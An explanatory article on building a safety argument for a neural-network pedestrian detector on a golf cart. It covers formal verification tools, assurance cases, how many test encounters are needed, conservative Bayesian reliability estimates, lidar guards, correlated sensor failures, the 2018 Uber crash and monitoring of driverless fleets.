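| TorchLean | Linear layers, ReLU, convolution, attention and others | Real numbers, 32-bit floating point, ranges | Ordinary processors; graphics-processor code is unverified |
| FloatLib | Basic arithmetic, square roots and fused multiply-add | Standard and user-defined formats, including small ones for machine learning | Software only |
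| Murray | Fully connected layers with ReLU and similar functions | 16-, 32- and 64-bit floating point | Hardware that follows the standard rounding rules |
| CompCert | C programs | The number types of C | Ordinary processors |

AI systems have begun to write such proofs. Murray developed the error-margin theory and its Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq checks every step, so a proof's validity does not depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A person still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one, and Murray reviewed the definitions, the main statements and the axioms, which concern standard properties of matrices. A separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, also written with AI, issues the certificates, and nobody has proved it correct. Murray checked that its core gives exactly the same results as the formally verified certifier on three networks.

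### What remains trusted without proof

Even if the cart's engineers combined all of these methods, they would still rely on several things that none of the proofs cover:

- **Graphics processors.** The proofs assume that the chip rounds as the standard specifies. Some systems instead replace very small numbers with zero, including TensorFlow's 32-bit calculations in Murray's experience. This changes the error limits and invalidates some of FloatLib's theorems. A defective chip could break any of the proofs.
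- **Closed libraries.** Engineers can't prove that the convolutions in NVIDIA's cuDNN match the network's definition. *TAO* cites a tool, FPRev, that works out the order in which a library adds numbers. This helps engineers choose the right error limit, but it is a measurement rather than a proof.
- **Input preparation.** A proof about the network starts with an array of numbers. If the code on the cart stretches the image or swaps its colours, the network receives an array that may lie outside the set the proof covers. Engineers can verify the resizing code separately, but not that the lens was clean or the camera pointed the right way.
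- **The property itself.** A checker can't confirm that 20 brightness levels are enough for the site, or that the box in the recorded image contains a pedestrian.

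## How the evidence combines into a safety argument

A label audit, a box-by-box comparison and a robustness proof each support a narrow statement. To conclude anything about pedestrian safety, the golf cart's engineers must connect such statements in one assurance case, under a top claim specific enough that evidence could disprove it. For example, they might claim that version 7 of the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters on this site, in dry daylight and at up to 18 km/h.

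An encounter begins when a person in the cart's path comes within 15 metres. The detector misses that person if it has not triggered the brakes by 7.5 metres, the cart's stopping distance at full speed. The cart takes 1.5 seconds to travel between these two points, during which the camera records 45 images.

With 200 encounters a day, the cart has 73,000 a year, so a detector that only just meets the claim misses about seven people a year. The detector therefore can't keep the site safe by itself, and the claim is useful only within a larger safety case where something else, such as the lidar guard, stops the cart when the detector misses someone.

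### Six subclaims

The table divides the claim into parts that evidence can support, and shows what the engineers lose if they take that evidence away.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: "pedestrian", "encounter" and "miss" cover everyone the cart could hit | Hazard analysis and observation of the site | The rate may be accurate but leave out a worker kneeling over a drain |
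| Data: the test encounters represent the site, and their labels are right | Filming records and independent relabelling | Nobody knows which conditions the rate applies to, or how many misses the labels hide |
| Trained model: it misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 | A test on 30,000 encounters kept out of training | The top claim has no number behind it |
| Deployed model: it detects the same people | A comparison on the cart's own computer | The rate describes a program on a desktop computer |
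| Supporting code: it delivers the right image and passes on every box in time | Sound static analysis, fuzzing and timing tests | A rare memory fault or delay could lose a detection |
| Tools: the programs behind the evidence work | A separate counting program, file hashes and proof checkers | A counting fault could hide misses |

The argument doesn't depend equally on all six subclaims. The engineers could run all 30,000 recorded encounters through the complete software on the cart's computer, starting from the raw camera images. Recorded images don't change when the cart brakes, but the claim covers only the time before braking. This would test the top claim directly, so the argument would no longer depend on the comparison between the trained and deployed models, though that comparison could still help find the cause of a miss.

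All six subclaims are still supported if the engineers drop a robustness proof. The proof is evidence that the detector copes with slightly noisier or brighter versions of the recorded images, but the engineers estimate the miss rate from the sample of encounters. Dropping the label check weakens the argument much more. If the labellers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000 and the detector misses the same people, the test records no misses even though the true miss rate is ten times the limit.

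Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and they distinguish two kinds. A video of the detector missing a child under the stated conditions is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. The discovery that all the filming took place in one week in June is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the reason for believing the claim, though the claim may still be true. Engineers can answer some defeaters with new evidence, but how to quantify the remaining doubts is still a research question.

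*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir et al., 2024) presents part of an assurance case for a car that parks itself. The requirement is that the moving car must not hit a pedestrian. The argument has branches for the requirements, the components and the complete system, and the branch for the object detector covers data, model, verification and monitoring in use. Sorokin and colleagues wrote this structure as logical rules. A program then runs the tools that supply the evidence and returns either a complete set of claims or the step that failed. When a requirement changes, the program redoes only the claims that depend on it.

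This saves a lot of clerical work, but people still have to decide whether the subclaims are sufficient. If nobody wrote a rule about label errors, the program would report the case as complete even if no subclaim covered them.

### How many encounters a test needs

If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no miss in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

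*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

For a rate of one in 10,000, the test needs 29,956 encounters. Filming them at 200 a day takes about 150 days. If the engineers decide in advance to allow one miss, they need about 47,000 encounters, and about 63,000 if they allow two.

The detector must be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One that misses exactly one person in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. Even one that misses one in 100,000 has a 26% chance of failing.

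The result is an average over the mix of people in the test. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 encounters involve wheelchair users. Even if the sensor detects all 30, its miss rate for that group could still be almost one in ten, at 95% confidence. To claim one in 10,000 for wheelchair users, the engineers would need another 30,000 encounters with them. No ordinary site can supply that many, so the engineers would have to stage encounters, use simulation, or rely on the guard.

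Tests should be counted in encounters rather than images, because successive images are almost identical and another success on the same person adds very little. A camera records 30,000 images in under 17 minutes, but at 45 images per encounter these contain only 667 encounters, enough to support a failure rate of about one in 220 encounters.

Encounters can also resemble one another. If the same 50 employees walk past the cart every morning, the 600th success with each of them is weak evidence about a visitor. *Conservative Bayesian* methods, explained below, can allow for such dependence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the other evidence about reliability is weak, a cautious assessor can become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. This is because a long streak may mean either that the system is reliable or that the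 runs are repeating each other, and the assessor has to allow for the second explanation.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, list further conditions for a valid test. The engineers must select the tests at random from the circumstances of real use, the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and the future must resemble the past. Simply driving around does not select tests at random. For example, a driver who avoids the loading bay because it is awkward leaves out the encounters there.

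Retraining restarts the count of test encounters, because the new version may miss different people even if its average accuracy stays the same. If the engineers retrain every month and test only on new encounters, they collect 6,000 per version, which is too few to support a miss rate below one in 2,000.

The engineers can replay the old recordings through the new version if nobody has used them for training. But the more versions they test this way, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of one in 10,000, and release the first that gets through the test without a miss. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so if the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

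A miss during the test should also stay on the record after someone fixes its cause. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work for the point that keeping the failure in the count, and assuming the repair changed nothing, is more cautious than starting again as if the failure had never happened.

### What prior confidence adds

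Tests alone provide little evidence that a system will run for a long time without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about 50%. Similarly, if every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after *n* successes the probability of *n* more is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), just over a half.

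Conservative Bayesian inference improves on this by adding a belief that the engineers held before the test. Suppose they are 95% confident that a system has no faults, meaning that it will never fail in its stated use. They have no idea how often it fails if that belief is wrong. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that in the worst case a faulty system has one particular failure probability *q*, which the calculation can find:

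1. A system passes *n* tests either because it is fault-free or because it is faulty and lucky. The probability is 0.95 + 0.05(1 − *q*)ⁿ.
2. The probability that it passes those tests and then 10*n* more is 0.95 + 0.05(1 − *q*)¹¹ⁿ.
3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance of 10*n* further successes once the system has passed *n* tests.
4. With *x* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ, this chance is *R* = (0.95 + 0.05*x*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*).
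5. The engineers look for the *x* that makes *R* smallest. It is about 0.784, which gives *R* = 0.964.

The worst case is a system that fails rarely enough to pass the tests but often enough to fail within the next 10*n* uses. A system that fails often would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and one that fails extremely rarely will probably survive the later uses too. With 3,000 tests, the most dangerous faulty system fails about once in 12,000 uses, so it has a good chance of passing the tests but a poor chance of getting through the next 30,000 uses without failing.

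Bloomfield and Rushby state the rule as a factor of ten. With 95% confidence in the absence of faults, *n* failure-free hours make another 10*n* likely. They do not give the probability, but Salako and Muhammad's general formula also yields 96.4%. The calculation agrees with the examples in Strigini and Povyakalo, who report that with 50% prior confidence, a year without failures makes a second at least 80% likely. The formula gives 82.8%.

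The table shows how the worst case depends on the prior confidence.

| Prior confidence in no faults | Chance of *n* more successes | Chance of 10*n* more successes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 15.7% |

In the right-hand column, most of the confidence comes from the prior. If a system has a 95% probability of being fault-free before testing, it already has at least a 95% chance of surviving any number of uses, and the tests raise that only to 96.4%. The method is sound, but quoting the 96.4% as a test result would be misleading, because it mostly reflects an opinion held before the tests.

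The cautious approach can also require many more tests. Salako and Muhammad compare it with the assumption that all failure probabilities are equally plausible. An assessor who makes that assumption needs 4,602 tests without a failure to be 99% sure of 46 successes in a row, while one who commits only to parts of it, and takes the worst case for the rest, needs 46,861.

### Whether a network can earn that confidence

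Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of support for a prior. The organisation may have used the same process to build a series of similar products that turned out to be fault-free, or it may know from experience that its verification catches nearly all faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop the argument from previous similar systems in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. In both cases the past is uncertain, because nobody can know that an old product had no faults, only that it ran for a long time without showing any.

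Such arguments are reasonable for a few hundred lines of braking code that a sound analyser has checked and a prover has verified. They fail for the pedestrian detector because "no faults" would mean that it never misses anyone in its domain. If the test images contain a single missed pedestrian who meets the definition, the engineers already know that this is false, and the probability of fault-freeness falls to zero. Since they have said nothing about how often a faulty system fails, they can no longer make a useful worst-case prediction.

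Strigini and Povyakalo offer a weaker assumption, quasi-fault-freeness, in which the system fails very rarely instead of never. This assumption gives much less assurance about future operation. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that the detector misses at most one person in 100,000, and it then completes 3,000 encounters without a miss. The worst-case chance that it completes 30,000 more without a miss is about 71%, compared with 96.4% if the engineers were 95% confident that it never misses.

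The engineers would still have to justify the 95%. The obvious evidence is the team's earlier detectors, but it is hard to show that two networks are similar when retraining on identical data can change which people they miss. The team would need a record of many detectors, each with a measured rate in the field, and a good argument that the newest one is comparable to the others. Until someone has that record, the engineers can use conservative Bayesian inference only for the guard and the supporting code, and have to rely on the 30,000 encounters for the network.

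### Guard the network or assure it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two responses to this. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they can assure. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to assure the network itself through careful training, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the first approach but accept that many systems need both.

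Guards are useful because a narrow question is much easier to answer. The cart's lidar guard only has to detect whether anything solid is within 7.5 metres ahead, not recognise a pedestrian, and it can do this from the geometry of reflected light without any training. The guard's software may be short enough to verify completely, and it needs no new assurance when the engineers retrain the camera detector. Guards work even better for an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, because a conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

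Designers can also change the task so that a simple guard is good enough. At half the cart's full speed, the stopping distance falls from 7.5 to 2.5 metres, so the guard has a much smaller area to watch and fewer bushes and signposts to brake for. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle its own track, which removes most of the need for learned perception.

The best argument for assuring the network is that simple guards act late and cover too few hazards. A guard that waits until something is 7.5 metres away brakes hard every time, while a detector that recognises a person on the kerb can slow the cart gently beforehand. Collisions straight ahead are also only one of many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking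 was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

A guard that handles those cases needs data on where other road users are and where they are heading. Getting that data requires learned perception, so the guard has the same assurance problem as the component it guards. Several published guards check only the vehicle's planned actions, using the same list of objects as the main controller. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, these guards will approve a route that would hit that pedestrian.

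A second perception system with its own sensors can reduce this risk. It could be simpler than the main one, for example by putting a generous safety box around every object without identifying it. Bloomfield and Rushby find it intuitive that a simpler model of the surroundings would be more trustworthy, but they admit that it is difficult to assure credibly.

One proposed arrangement follows nuclear power stations, which have three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when conditions drift, and a shutdown system guarantees a safe stop. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard. On a vehicle, a learned safety layer would take the place of the limitation system. It would handle most of the main controller's errors smoothly, so the simple emergency brake would act rarely enough for passengers to tolerate. The safety case relies on the brake,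 so it only has to show that the learned layer makes emergency stops less frequent.

For the golf cart, effort is better spent on the guard, because the cart is slow, its site is private, and an unnecessary stop does little harm. Even a simple guard needs its own evidence, though, because in the laboratory tests the lidar missed an obstacle in the blind spot it was there to cover. On a motorway, braking hard for every unidentified object is itself dangerous, so the argument has to rely more on the network.

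### Two sensors that fail together

Suppose the camera detector and the lidar guard each miss one person in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. If one camera miss in ten happens in conditions that also make the lidar miss the person, the joint rate is 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, which is a thousand times higher.

The two sensors can fail together without sharing a part if the same situations are difficult for both. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, perhaps because the person is lying on the ground in a dark coat. Each sensor misses 1% of the people in hard encounters and nobody in the others, so its overall miss rate is 10⁻⁴. Even if the sensors' errors are independent within the hard encounters, the fraction of all pedestrians missed by both is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the 10⁻⁸ we would get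 by multiplying the overall miss rates.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call the assumption of independent failures unrealistic. The TIGARS recommendations also tell engineers not to assume independence, and Bloomfield and colleagues advise them to base estimates of the correlation between failures on experimental data where possible.

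The engineers can, with effort, collect enough data to support a joint rate of 10⁻⁵, but they have no practical way to support 10⁻⁸. Demonstrating 10⁻⁸ directly would take 300 million encounters, or about 4,100 years for one cart. Demonstrating 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 encounters, or about four years for one cart and five months for ten. At the camera's claimed miss rate, those 300,000 encounters would also produce about 30 camera misses, which is just enough to tell whether the lidar also misses one in ten of those people or one in two.

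One argument doesn't require the detector and the guard to fail independently. Suppose the engineers are 95% sure that the guard never fails in its domain. The two can fail together only if the engineers are wrong, which has a probability of 5%, and the joint rate is then at most the detector's own 10⁻⁴. The overall probability of joint failure is therefore at most 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, provided that the detector's rate doesn't depend on whether the guard is perfect. This argument suits a guard whose logic is fully verified better than it suits a real lidar, because a wet black coat can reflect too little light for the lidar to detect even if its software is verified.

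### The Uber crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary page, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the vehicle was a modified Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's automated driving system. The road was dry and had street lighting, and an operator sat in the driver's seat.

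The vehicle carried cameras, radars and a lidar. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the investigators' record of how the system classified Herzberg in the seconds before the impact:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
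| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

The system had been detecting her for more than five seconds. At full speed, the golf cart would travel 28 metres in 5.6 seconds, nearly four times its stopping distance. But the system kept changing its classification of her, so the software that tracks moving objects never established where she was going. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the investigators' finding that the system never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

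Bloomfield and Rushby blame the way the system combined its sensors. Its priority scheme favored one sensor and then another, while each sensor's own classification was also changing. The record supports the changing classifications more than the switching between sensors. Every entry after the initial radar reading comes from the lidar, so most of the listed changes were in that one sensor's classifications.

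The crash shows why the definition of a miss matters in the cart's top claim. A test that counted a success whenever the detector drew a box around Herzberg would have recorded repeated successes. Under the cart's definition, the detector would have missed her because it did not trigger the brakes in time. A guard that brakes for any solid object in the vehicle's path, whatever its category, would also have had an object to brake for.

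The human safeguard failed in the same seconds because the operator was looking down at her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one less than five months earlier. Uber's testing unit also had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. That result comes from replaying the accident that prompted the revision, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual encounter.

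Newer designs try to prevent such flickering by giving more weight to the system's existing model of its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one in which the vehicle predicts what its sensors should report next and treats a large error as a surprise. If a tracked person vanishes between one image and the next, the system keeps them in its model, because something may be hiding them, and slows down. The design is attractive because every image tests the previous prediction. They judge that its assurance would still be weak, so they would keep the emergency brake as a backup.

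### Monitoring the cart in service

The assurance case for the cart depends on assumptions that can stop being true after launch. A new building may cast shadows across the path, or a school may open next door. Engineers can watch for such changes with safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the case, each with a set limit. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay a metre away from pedestrians. Repeated breaches by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, but across a fleet they suggest that the design or the safety case is wrong.

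On the golf cart, a useful indicator is how often the lidar guard stops the cart for a person the camera detector had not reported, since each such stop is probably a miss by the detector. The top claim allows about seven misses in a year's 73,000 encounters. If engineers review the recordings and confirm 20 in the first year, they can be confident that the claim is false. A low count is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because it leaves out people whom both sensors missed.

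In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues propose connecting such monitors to the assurance case. Each monitored claim has a condition or a minimum confidence, for example 0.95. When a monitor detects a breach, the software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the log. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and regenerate evidence where needed, starting with the claims that matter most and take the least effort. So far the team has implemented only the design stage, for a hypothetical robot that inspects a nuclear store.

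Reopening a claim about the pedestrian detector should change how the cart operates. If the detector starts missing more pedestrians at one corner, the operator can lower the cart's speed there the same day, long before a new detector has passed its 30,000 encounters.

### Evidence from driverless fleets

Driverless taxis provide more evidence than any test site can, but still little compared with what is needed to assess the rarest harms. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over ten per billion miles. By the same 3/*p* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse, and about three billion to show that it is ten times better. Even a tenfold improvement might not satisfy the public. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said it would be nowhere near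 enough, because 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would still be a disaster.

Injuries and minor collisions are far more common than deaths, so a fleet operator can compare those rates with human drivers' much sooner. The comparison covers the whole vehicle, including its guards, its maps and any remote staff, not the pedestrian detector alone. A supplier who sold the same detector to the golf cart's makers therefore could not apply the result to a cart with one camera and one lidar. The data also span many software versions, so a good two-year record partly reflects detectors no longer in use.

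Single accidents can be more informative than averages because they show what the requirement left out. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged her for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, although its poor initial response probably contributed to the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. The claim about the golf cart doesn't cover this case either, because it defines an encounter as starting when a person ahead comes within 15 metres. A perfect detection record over 30,000 encounters would therefore provide no evidence about what the cart does when someone is underneath it.

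Collision statistics also leave out harm the vehicles cause without a collision. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis obstructed emergency responders, and a lower miss rate would not have prevented a taxi from blocking a fire engine.

Operators can build confidence in a fleet gradually. In Bloomfield and Rushby's bootstrapping scheme, a small fleet starts with enough evidence for its first year, and each year without failures supports a longer or larger deployment. Under the factor of ten, engineers would need 10,000 failure-free hours of testing to be confident of 100,000 hours in the first year. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that the earliest passengers face the greatest risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider it ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start. The scheme also depends on the 95% prior confidence, so it works for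 a vehicle that relies on a well-assured guard for safety, but not for one that relies on the network alone.

When a fleet reveals a fault, repairing it normally helps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and fixing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps running and some repairs are imperfect. That model fits a corrected line of braking code better than a retrained detector, because retraining may cause the detector to miss people it used to find.
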